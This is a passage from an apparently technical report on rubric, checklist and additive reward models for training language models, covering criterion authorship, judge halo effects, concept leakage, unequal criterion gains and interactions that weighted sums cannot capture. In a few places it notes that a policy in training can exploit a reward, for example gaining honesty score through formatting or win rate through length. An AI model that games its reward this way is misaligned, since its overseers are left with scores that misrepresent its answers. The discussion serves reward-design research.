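The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adding, because the explicit version used four hand-picked weights and other weights might have closed the gap. In a separate test of rubric design, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. For these rubrics, covering more aspects of an answer seems to have mattered more than ranking them by importance.

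### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote HealthBench's roughly 48,000 criteria, just under ten per conversation. That much expert work is expensive, so language models write most training rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues gave a model the question and a reference answer and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria, each one sentence long and understandable without outside knowledge. To test how much the source of a rubric matters, they trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Policies trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the model saw the reference answers and 32.0% when it didn't. Training on direct ratings against the reference answer, with no rubric, gave 31.7%. On these figures, a model can replace the physicians if it has a good answer to work from, but without one its rubrics lose most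 of their advantage over direct rating.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found a larger advantage for rubrics written by people. They compared rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini with human ones, written by annotators for everyday prompts and by experts for science and mathematics problems. Policies trained with the human rubrics did better on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, a test that compares answers to general requests, the win rate was 46.4% with human rubrics and 39.5% with o3-mini's.

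In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. They generate each rubric in three stages. First, a model writes criteria based on a sample answer, following principles such as testing only one thing per criterion. Then the system pools the criteria from several models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts. Finally, a model is shown two excellent answers and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles an edge case efficiently.

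The last stage is there because a rubric that every answer passes provides no training signal. If all the answers in a GRPO group get full marks, none is above average. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics.

Each stage improved the HealthBench score. Qwen3-14B scored 60.9 when trained on rubrics that a single model wrote without these steps, and 63.8, 65.0 and 66.2 as the steps were added in turn. Adding penalties for mistakes lowered the score to 63.2, and the final rubrics use only positive weights. The researchers attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. Without those criteria, an answer can lose points for an error only if a positive criterion requires the error's absence.

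With a preliminary round of training on GPT-5.1's best answers, the same small model reached 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. It did not match GPT-5 in general, scoring 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond against GPT-5's 85.7. Training on medical rubrics may teach a model medicine, but it also teaches the kind of answer that those rubrics reward, and HealthBench measures both.

### Checklists compared with reward models

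*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with the alternatives, including ArmoRM. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had small models write answers of varying quality, so that each checklist would cover the ways an answer could fail. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then used these answers to write a list of yes-or-no questions for each instruction, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each question.

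The same large model scored each answer on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. For questions that a program can answer, such as whether a text contains three commas, they also had the model write a short program and averaged its result with the model's score. Of two answers, they preferred the one with the higher weighted average over all questions. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

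The other methods in the table used the same training procedure but chose the preferred answer differently. Skywork is an ordinary reward model with 27 billion parameters. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the FollowBench figure is the percentage of answers that meet every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval report win rates on general requests.

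| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved the policy on all five tests. The paper's title overstates the results in the last two columns, where Skywork did better on both tests and much better on AlpacaEval. The most informative comparison is with the judge that had no checklist, because the same 72-billion-parameter model did the scoring in both cases. The checklist did better on every test, so its advantage cannot come only from using a large judge.

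Checklists did worse than both reward models on the safety cases in RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method picks the better of two answers. They chose correctly in 71.4% of these cases, against 90.5% for ArmoRM, and the researchers don't offer them as a substitute for safety training. Scoring the answers with checklists also took a lot of computing time, about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Collecting five scores per question instead of 25 cut that time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

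The researchers define an acceptable answer as one that gets a yes on every question in its checklist. Their reward doesn't enforce that definition, because it is a weighted average that gives credit for each question separately. An answer that fails one question badly can still score higher than one that narrowly falls short on several.

### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written in advance covers only what its author thought of. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. Its only criterion is that the answer must mention that limewater turns milky. Two answers meet it and both get full marks, even though one adds a useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility.

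Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such differences as they appear. At each training step, the current policy and a control model answer the same prompt. The control is either the original policy or the policy from the previous step. The system shows o3-mini pairs of these answers together with the existing rubric and asks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. O3-mini turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights. Comparing eight pairs and removing duplicates produces about eight new criteria, which the system adds to the human-written rubric before computing the rewards.

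This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0% when the previous policy was the control. Part of that gain came from longer answers, since the win rate rose less, from 28.0% to 30.4%, on a version of the test that corrects for length. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 44.4%, and writing new criteria from one answer at a time gave 48.1%. Comparing answers in pairs therefore seems important to the method.

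Rezaei and colleagues also offer a mathematical justification. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which the rubric leaves out, and show that the error in the training update is at most a constant times the total size of the missing weights. Finding a missing criterion therefore lowers the limit on the error. The argument depends on true quality being a sum. If the value of a detailed answer depends on whether it is correct, scoring detail and correctness separately leaves an error that adding more separate criteria will not remove.

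Online criteria also make the reward harder to audit. A person can read a fixed rubric before training begins, but OnlineRubrics adds some criteria during training in response to the policy's answers, so an auditor would have to keep checking throughout the run.

### A developer's account of using rubrics

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical language model that the South Korean company NAVER built from the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT. NAVER uses rubric rewards only for open-ended consultations with patients and clinicians, which have no single right answer. Examination questions and diagnoses have reference answers, so the reward for those depends on whether the model's answer matches the reference.

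The company first trained a consultation model on 50,000 example responses. It then ran reinforcement learning on 10,000 simulated conversations, half with lay users and half with clinicians. The language model Kimi-K3 had written a rubric for each conversation, based on the conversation alone. Each rubric gave positive weights to desirable features of a reply and negative weights to possible mistakes. In a final stage, which used 2,000 conversations, new rubrics were written during training from the policy's current answers and fixed reference responses by several other models.

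NAVER then combined this consultation model with its specialists for the other tasks. Without extended reasoning, the score on HealthBench Hard rose from 22.95 for the original model to 41.87 for the combined model. The gain comes from the whole procedure, including the example responses and the final combination, and the scores are not adjusted for response length.

NAVER trained the specialists separately because improving one medical skill can damage another. The report cites ConRub-Med, an earlier project that applied rubric-based reinforcement learning to the open model Qwen3-32B. The model's HealthBench Hard score rose from 9.46 to 33.17, but its score on MedXpertQA Text, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, fell from 22.41 to 17.55.

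## Checking that each score and weight means what its label says

An auditor can read every score and weight in an additive reward model, but these are informative only to the extent that their labels are accurate. Two components may measure the same quality, or a score may depend on something its name leaves out. Developers can test for these faults before they train a policy on the reward.

### One quality under several names

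ArmoRM has separate heads for helpfulness and correctness, both based on ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report how closely people's ratings of each attribute followed their ratings of helpfulness in both that dataset and its successor.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
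| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

When scores in a sum share a quality, the sum counts that quality more than once. Suppose a reward adds helpfulness, correctness and safety with equal weights, and each score has a standard deviation of 1. If helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 and safety is unrelated to both, the first two terms together have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.94), or 1.97. Whatever they share therefore moves the total about twice as much as safety does, even though the three weights are equal.

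A high correlation doesn't show that the raters made mistakes, since wrong answers are usually unhelpful. Two attributes can also be related despite a low correlation if one of them barely varies. Coherence in HelpSteer2, for example, averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left it little room to vary. The researchers suggest that correctness became a better predictor of helpfulness because nearly all the answers were now coherent, so they differed mainly in factual accuracy. Correlations therefore depend on the answers as well as the attributes, and a developer should measure them on answers like those the policy will write.

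Overlap can also occur inside the network. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, to compare the directions in ArmoRM's hidden states that correspond to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. ArmoRM's correction for verbosity removes overlap with the verbosity head only.

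*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* criticises ArmoRM for repeating concept definitions and for not evaluating the concepts individually. A simple evaluation would compare the heads' predictions with ratings held out from training. If the helpfulness head predicts correctness ratings as well as the correctness head does, the two names don't mark a real distinction.

### Halo effects and interference between criteria

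Some of the correlation can come from the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented this effect in human ratings in 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites his work as a reason to have a judge consider one criterion at a time.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect in twelve language models that marked 977 Portuguese examination essays on five competencies. A judge's five marks can correlate without a halo effect, because a student who argues well often writes well too. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's quality, each judge's severity and the difficulty of each competency, and then correlated the remaining errors. These correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges.

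Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect. Among six inexpensive judges, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The models don't seem worse than people in this respect. On English essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, while two trained human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. These figures are comparable only within one analysis, because the same raters had much lower values when Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to human marks alone.

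With a rubric, a judge's verdict on one criterion can also change with the other criteria on the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and tests for it in four ways:

- comparing the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on it in the full list
- comparing a shorter list with a longer one that contains it
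- changing the order of the list
- adding irrelevant criteria from another conversation

The open model Qwen3-32B graded HealthBench answers in two ways, with a separate call for each criterion and with a single call for all of them. The two methods gave the same verdict on 89% of individual criteria, but they matched on every criterion for only 36% of answers. The second figure is much lower because an answer can have up to ten criteria, and one changed verdict is enough to break the match. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because repeated runs of the same method agreed at least 98% of the time.

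The researchers also trained judges to give the same verdicts in a single call as they did in separate calls. On a dataset of scientific questions, this training raised the share of fully consistent answers from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B, but it did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. The training uses the judge's verdicts from separate calls as the correct answers, so greater consistency does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

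Scoring each quality in a separate call takes more computation and can't remove overlap between the qualities themselves. Go and colleagues asked their thirteen questions one at a time, and most of the scores still rose and fell together.

### Information that the label leaves out

A score can predict its own label well and still contain other information, which researchers call leakage. This can happen because a concept score is usually a continuous number, while the labels used to train it are often yes or no. The labels determine only which side of a threshold the score should fall on, so the network can encode other information in how far the score is from the threshold.

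Suppose people like tidy formatting, but a reward model has no component for it. Its honesty score might be 0.8 for a plain honest answer and 0.9 for a tidy honest one, and 0.1 for a plain dishonest answer and 0.2 for a tidy dishonest one. A threshold of 0.5 still separates honest answers from dishonest ones correctly, and the total predicts people's choices better. Training for accuracy on both honesty labels and people's choices will therefore favour this solution. A developer who later raises the weight on honesty will also raise the reward for formatting.

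In image recognition, the scores in concept bottleneck models can also contain information that their labels don't describe. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stored the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helped it to classify the person in the picture as male. One test is to predict the outcome using only concepts that should be irrelevant to it. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the outcome better than their true labels do, the scores contain extra information.

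Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish information about the outcome from information about other concepts. They measure the first kind, for each concept, as

leakage = max(0, I(predicted concept; outcome) − I(true concept; outcome)) / H(outcome)

where H is entropy and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The measure for the second kind similarly compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much their true values do.

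Another test is to replace the predicted concepts with their true values and see whether the model still predicts the outcome. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same images. Both had accuracies that rounded to 100% on the concepts and the outcome. Given the true concept values, one did as well as a final layer trained on those values from the start. The other did 67 percentage points worse, because its final layer relied on information that the true values didn't contain. The two models differed in how much emphasis training had put on getting the concepts right.

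A model can pass this test and still leak. A low leakage score also doesn't show that a model bases its decisions on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a model that scored near zero because it predicted the outcome directly from the image, so its concepts contained no extra information.

Leakage depends on how the model is trained. Parisini and colleagues found more of it when training put little weight on concept accuracy, and some remained even when the weight was high. Leakage cannot occur in a model that learns the concepts separately and reduces each one to yes or no before the final step. The concept bottleneck reward model is vulnerable to leakage because it learns concepts and preferences together, while ArmoRM's frozen heads are safer. Yes-or-no verdicts from an unchanged judge leave the least room for hidden information, but a halo can still change a verdict.

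*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete and a model restricted to them will predict badly. It proposes allowing leakage but training the model to also predict well when a person supplies the true concept values.

This may be enough for a doctor who corrects a diagnostic model while using it. It is less reassuring for a reward model, because nobody supplies the correct honesty score for each answer during reinforcement learning. Training rewards the policy for anything that raises the model's honesty score, including any formatting the score happens to favor. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may exploit accidental patterns in this way, but considers this a general problem of neural networks.

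### Contributions and causes

A component's contribution to a score may not be the reason for the score. Nadaf tested whether contribution and causal importance agree inside two reward models, ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork.

Each network has 32 layers with two sublayers each, so 64 sublayers add to the final hidden state. Because the reward is a linear function of that state, it can be split into one contribution per sublayer, a calculation called linear attribution. To measure a sublayer's causal importance, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced that sublayer's output with its output for the rejected answer, and recorded the change in reward.

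The full study used about 695 pairs from RewardBench for each model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity. Attributions were consistently large at the end of the network. In each of the three larger categories, the last sublayer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs.

Nadaf compared contributions with causal importance on far fewer pairs, only one from each of the three larger categories. Measuring the causal effects requires replacing every sublayer in turn, which takes about half an hour per pair. The rank correlation between the size of a sublayer's contribution and the size of its causal effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Individual pairs ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. Three pairs per model are enough to show that the rankings can disagree,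 but not to estimate how much they usually disagree.

Nadaf's explanation is that the network can compensate for a change in a late sublayer through parallel paths, while everything later depends on the early ones. This makes sense for most of the network but can't account for the last sublayer, which had the largest contribution on Skywork's helpfulness pair and almost no causal effect. Only a normalisation step and the reward calculation come after it, so nothing is left to compensate. It may have contributed almost the same amount for both answers, in which case swapping its outputs would change little.

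These results don't test ArmoRM's nineteen named heads. The 64 sublayers come before the heads and have no names, and by default the library averages the directions of the nineteen heads, which leaves out the gate. The total is just a weighted sum of the head scores, so in that last step each head's contribution to the total is also its causal effect on it.

It is still unclear which features of an answer affect the correctness score. A developer can investigate by changing one feature, such as how confident the answer sounds, and scoring the answer again. The reward-lens library includes probes that do this. In its default set, ArmoRM gave higher rewards to the more confident versions, while Skywork gave lower ones. None of ArmoRM's heads is named for confidence, so if ArmoRM's preference is real, it must act through heads with other names. However, the result rests on two pairs of answers,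 and Nadaf recommends using many more.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

Sunkavalli's twelve judges differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in their average marks for the same essays. If a judge scores every answer lower by the same amount, the reward model isn't affected, because the difference cancels when the model compares answers to the same prompt. But the wider the gap between a judge's scores for answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, the more that criterion counts.

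*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* calls this gap the criterion's reward gain. A criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by its gain. In the following invented example, all three criteria have a stated weight of 1/3, but the judge is much surer about the third than about the other two.

| Criterion | Average score if met | Average score if not met | Gain | Effective weight |
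|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the right dose | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Explains the main risk | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ends with a summary | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Answer A meets the first two criteria and Answer B meets only the third. If each answer gets the average scores in the table, A's reward is (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.05)/3 = 0.42 and B's is (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.95)/3 = 0.55. B gets the higher reward even though it meets fewer criteria and the judge is right on average about all three.

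The difference between two rewards splits exactly into three parts. The first is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. Here that is 0.16 in favour of A, which meets one more criterion. The second is the effect of unequal gains, which is 0.29 in favour of B. The third comes from scores that differ from the judge's averages, and is zero here.

Correcting this by rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the rankings less accurate. The researchers tried it using the true labels, with the open model Mistral-7B as the judge. The share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another. This is partly because rescaling also magnifies noise. Dividing a criterion's score by a gain of 0.2 makes every random error in it five times as large.

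Unequal gains can also help when the answer that meets more criteria meets those with large gains. On the first dataset, the original scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the right answer and 86.44% when it favoured the wrong one. The experiment counts the answer that meets more criteria as right, so it treats all criteria as equally important and doesn't test which answer people would prefer.

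Measuring gains on a labelled sample is still worthwhile. If an important criterion has a small gain, the judge can hardly tell success from failure on it, and clearer wording may help more than a larger weight. This check won't reveal weights distorted by interactions that the sum omits, or judge errors that grow during training.

### Minor and duplicate criteria

Even if every gain were the same, several minor criteria could together outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. One answer names Paris, but a wrong answer scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing. If these are the only three criteria and they are weighted equally, the wrong answer gets 2/3 and the right one gets 1/3.

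Duplicate criteria have a similar effect. In another of their examples, about the effects of longer hours, one answer explains both benefits and drawbacks but loses to a less informative answer whose single recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

To set better weights, Yang and colleagues ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more for the prompt. They ask about each pair in both orders and accept the result only if it is the same both times. The more important criterion should then have α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. They turn these ratios into one set of weights with a standard calculation, the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, they ask the model to reconsider them. Ten criteria require 90 questions, but the weights then apply to every answer to that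 prompt.

The researchers report that this method beats equal weights on six preference benchmarks. In the capital-city example, the outcome depends heavily on α. If correctness beats both minor criteria and those two tie, the weights are in the ratio α : 1 : 1. With α = 3, the right answer gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. With α = 2, the answers tie. In general, more than α equally minor criteria together outweigh one essential criterion.

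The method doesn't correct for duplicate criteria either. The language model can rate overlapping criteria as equally important. Each then keeps its full weight, and the sum still rewards the same recommendation three times. To find duplicates, a developer can remove one of two similar criteria and check whether the ranking of answers changes.

### How much of the score survives a serious failure

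*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults like these in a taxonomy called RIFT. Its nine categories are subjective language, requirements with no clear basis for checking, criteria that combine several demands, missing criteria, criteria unrelated to the task, too much rigidity, redundancy, criteria that are easy to exploit, and badly set weights.

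The researchers took 60 rubrics written by human experts and made 720 damaged versions, each with one of the first eight faults. They measured 17 properties of each rubric, such as how similar its criteria are to one another. A simple classifier used the changes in these measurements to identify the fault and was correct 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was correct 56.7% of the time from reading the rubrics. The classifier had an advantage because it could use the undamaged version of each rubric as a reference, which a developer checking a new rubric wouldn't have.

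Most of these measurements depend only on the wording of the criteria, so they can't detect bad weights. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to others without changing any text, 16 of the 17 measurements showed no effect. They therefore check the weights separately, using a panel of five experts, all simulated by GPT-5.5, who vote on whether each criterion is essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the panel tended to consider the higher-weighted criteria less essential. This shows that the panel disagreed with the rubrics' human writers, but not which of them was right.

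A further check, failure score retention, measures how much of the score an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and doing everything else right. A core criterion is one that most of the panel considers essential. The retained share for criterion i is

1 − |wᵢ| / (total size of all the weights)

and the measure takes the highest value among the core criteria, which is the value for the one with the smallest weight. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric discussed earlier, the weights have a total size of 23 and the criterion for the right dose has a weight of 5. If the dose were the only core criterion, retention would be 1 − 5/23, so an answer that got only the dose wrong would keep 78% of the score.

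The 60 expert rubrics had an average retention of 0.95, so an answer could typically fail something essential and lose only 5% of the score. Length explains part of this, since a rubric of twenty equally weighted criteria has a retention of 0.95 if even one is core, however well its author chose them. The panel also applied "essential" broadly, and its core criteria held about 84% of the total weight on average. Because retention reflects only the core criterion with the smallest weight, a rubric could assign 40% of the total weight to the correct dose and still have a retention of 0.95 because of a less important core criterion. For an audit, it is more informative to calculate the retained share for each core criterion and look first at those whose failure would make the answer dangerous or useless.

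## What a weighted sum of scores cannot express

Even if every score in an additive reward model were labeled accurately, the sum would leave out interactions between components. Confidence, for example, helps the reader when an answer is right and misleads them when it is wrong, but a sum with fixed weights has to give confidence the same weight in both cases.

### Measuring an interaction

Suppose an answer can be right or wrong, and hedged or confident, and people value the four combinations as follows.

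| | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Right | 6 | 10 |

Confidence adds 4 to the value of a right answer and takes 2 from the value of a wrong one. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 4 − (−2) = 6. For any two yes/no components it is

interaction = v₁₁ − v₁₀ − v₀₁ + v₀₀

where v₁₀ is the value of an answer that meets the first component but not the second, and so on. Here that gives 10 − 6 − 0 + 2 = 6. In an additive function the result is always zero.

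An additive model can therefore only approximate these values. If the four cases are equally common, the fit with the smallest average squared error starts at 0.5 and adds 7 if the answer is right and 1 if it is confident. The fitted values are 0.5 and 1.5 for the wrong answers and 7.5 and 8.5 for the right ones. Each is off by 1.5, a quarter of the interaction. The model still ranks the two right answers correctly, but it reverses the order of the two wrong ones, so if every candidate in best-of-n selection were wrong, the system would return a confident one.

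The fitted weight on confidence also depends on which answers are in the data. When confidence is independent of correctness, the weight is the average of the two effects, weighted by how common right and wrong answers are. If 90% of answers are right, the weight is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.4. The model now rewards confident errors more than three times as strongly, although nobody's values have changed. If only 20% of answers are right, the weight is −0.8, and the model penalises confidence in right answers too. The weight also changes if confidence and correctness are correlated. If half the answers are right, and half of the right ones but only a tenth of the wrong ones are confident, the weight is 2.4.

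Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of numerical values, but the problem remains. If the four values are the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the confident wrong answer over the hedged wrong one 12% of the time. An additive reward fitted to many comparisons, spread equally over the six possible pairs, gives confidence a weight of about 0.2 and so predicts 55%. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

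*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) defines interaction for larger groups and continuous scores. A group of components interacts if the value cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the group. Three components can therefore interact in ways that pairwise effects cannot explain. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of pairs among k components as k(k − 1)/2, so including every pair of ArmoRM's nineteen heads would add 171 terms.

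### What a curve or a rescaled total can absorb

Some dependencies disappear if curves replace the weights, as in a generalised additive model. Others disappear if the model also rescales the total:

R = F(f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + fₖ(sₖ))

where F never decreases as the total rises. With a rescaled total the reward is no longer additive in the strict sense, since the same extra point can be worth more or less depending on the other components. But a person can still read it as a list of points and a rule for converting the total.

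| Dependence | Example | Do curves suffice? | Do curves and a rescaled total suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns on one component | A third example adds less than the first | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing returns shared by two components | A diagram and an example clarify the same point | No | Only if all other components lose value in the same way |
| Threshold on one component | Accuracy below 80% earns no credit for accuracy | Yes | Yes |
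| Veto | Dangerous advice makes the whole answer worthless | No | Yes, if F has a floor |
| Product of positive scores | Clarity multiplies the value of accuracy | No | Yes |
| Prerequisite for one component | An explanation counts only if the answer is right | No | Not if other components still count in wrong answers |
| Sign reversal | Confidence helps right answers and harms wrong ones | No | No |

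A change of scale can remove the interaction in a product. Suppose an answer's value is its accuracy score, 1 or 4, times its clarity score, 1 or 2. The four possible values are 1, 2, 4 and 8, with an interaction of 8 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Their base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with an interaction of zero, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. An additive model can learn the logarithms, and raising 2 to the power of its total recovers the original values. This works only if the scores are positive, since zero has no logarithm.

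Whether the last step is needed depends on how the developer uses the reward. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the answers, which is the same for the products and their logarithms. The Bradley-Terry formula converts differences in reward into preference probabilities. The best answer leads the second best by 4 points when the rewards are products and by 1 when they are logarithms, which gives probabilities of 98% and 73%. A model could therefore rank every answer correctly and still predict the wrong preference probabilities.

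A weighted sum needs a floor to enforce a veto, so that an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. For example, an answer could get 10 points for being safe and up to 3 for helpfulness, with the reward set to zero for totals of 3 or less and to the total minus 10 for the rest. A safe answer then earns its helpfulness score, and an unsafe one earns zero. The standard rubric formula has such a floor because it sets negative results to zero. It would enforce a veto if the penalty for a dangerous mistake were larger than all the positive weights together. Without the floor, a large penalty still puts every unsafe answer below every safe one, but an unsafe answer's reward still rises with its other merits.

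Even a rule that scores an answer by its weakest component can take this form when the scale has only a few levels. Suppose two components each have levels 1, 2 and 3, worth 0, 2 and 3 points respectively. Totals of 0 to 3 give a reward of 1, totals of 4 or 5 give 2, and a total of 6 gives 3. The reward is always the lower of the two levels. But someone who read only the points would think that a strong component can make up for a weak one.

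A prerequisite is harder to express as a sum when it applies to only one component. Suppose being right adds 5 to an answer's value, politeness adds 1 to any answer, and an explanation adds 3 to a right answer and nothing to a wrong one. Compare an answer that is polite but unexplained with one that is explained but curt. If both are right, their values are 6 and 8, so people prefer the explained one. If both are wrong, the values are 1 and 0, so people prefer the polite one. In any sum, correctness adds the same amount to both answers and drops out of the comparison, so the preference must be the same in both cases. Rescaling the total with F doesn't help, because F can turn a difference between two totals into a tie but cannot reverse it.

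By the same argument, a weighted sum cannot favor confidence in right answers and hedging in wrong ones, because confidence would need a positive weight in the first case and a negative weight in the second.

### When people's preferences fit a sum

Economists and mathematical psychologists worked out decades ago when a sum can reproduce a person's rankings. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013), first published in 1960, bases the answer on a result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. Consider a graph with one component on each axis and curves connecting the combinations a person values equally. A sum can represent the person's preferences if stretching and squeezing the two axes turns all these curves into parallel straight lines.

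The main condition is preferential independence, which means that when two answers have the same score on some component, changing that shared score must not change which answer a person prefers. The explanation example violates this condition because the preference between the polite answer and the explained one depended on whether both were right.

Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a general version of the theorem, building on Debreu and on a 1971 textbook by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. It applies when at least three components matter, the person can rank all combinations consistently, and small changes in the scores never make the ranking jump. Preferential independence then guarantees that there is one curve per component whose sum reproduces the whole ranking. These curves are unique except that their common unit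 can be changed and a constant can be added to each, so a statement such as "this step in accuracy is worth twice that step in clarity" has a definite meaning.

When only two components matter, independence isn't enough. A further condition is double cancellation. Write (a, t) for an answer with level a on the first component and level t on the second. If

(a, t) is at least as good as (b, s), and (b, u) is at least as good as (c, t),

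then (a, u) must be at least as good as (c, s). Any sum satisfies this, because adding the two inequalities makes b and t cancel. Wakker's theorem needs only the version in which "equally good" replaces "at least as good", known as the Thomsen condition.

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) built a table of preferences that breaks the rule. They do not name the two criteria, so this report calls them accuracy and clarity.

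| | Clarity 1 | Clarity 2 | Clarity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Accuracy 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Accuracy 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Nothing in it looks strange. More accuracy is always better, and so is more clarity. But three comparisons are enough to show that no sum can produce this ranking:

- The clearest, least accurate answer (6) beats the most accurate, least clear one (4), so going from level 1 to level 3 must be worth more for clarity than for accuracy.
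- Accuracy 3 with clarity 2 (8) beats accuracy 2 with clarity 3 (7), so the step from 2 to 3 must be worth more for accuracy.
- It follows that the step from 1 to 2 must be worth more for clarity. In the table, however, accuracy 2 with clarity 1 (3) beats accuracy 1 with clarity 2 (2).

The argument uses only the order of the values, so neither curves nor a rescaled total can get around it.

These conditions are hard to apply to a reward model. A checklist of yes/no criteria has no small changes in score, so the theorem for three or more components does not cover it. Wakker explains that the exact conditions for finite cases form an infinite sequence with no straightforward test. He also gives an example where the observations are compatible with each condition separately but not with all of them together. Labellers also make mistakes, so a few choices that break a condition may be noise.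 A more practical test is to choose two components that seem likely to interact, collect ratings for all four combinations and calculate the interaction directly.

### How badly an additive model can fail

Kitch and Shah study people who score something on several criteria and then give it an overall score. They assume only that raising a criterion never lowers the overall score. The confident-error example breaks this assumption, so their results concern milder interactions than that one.

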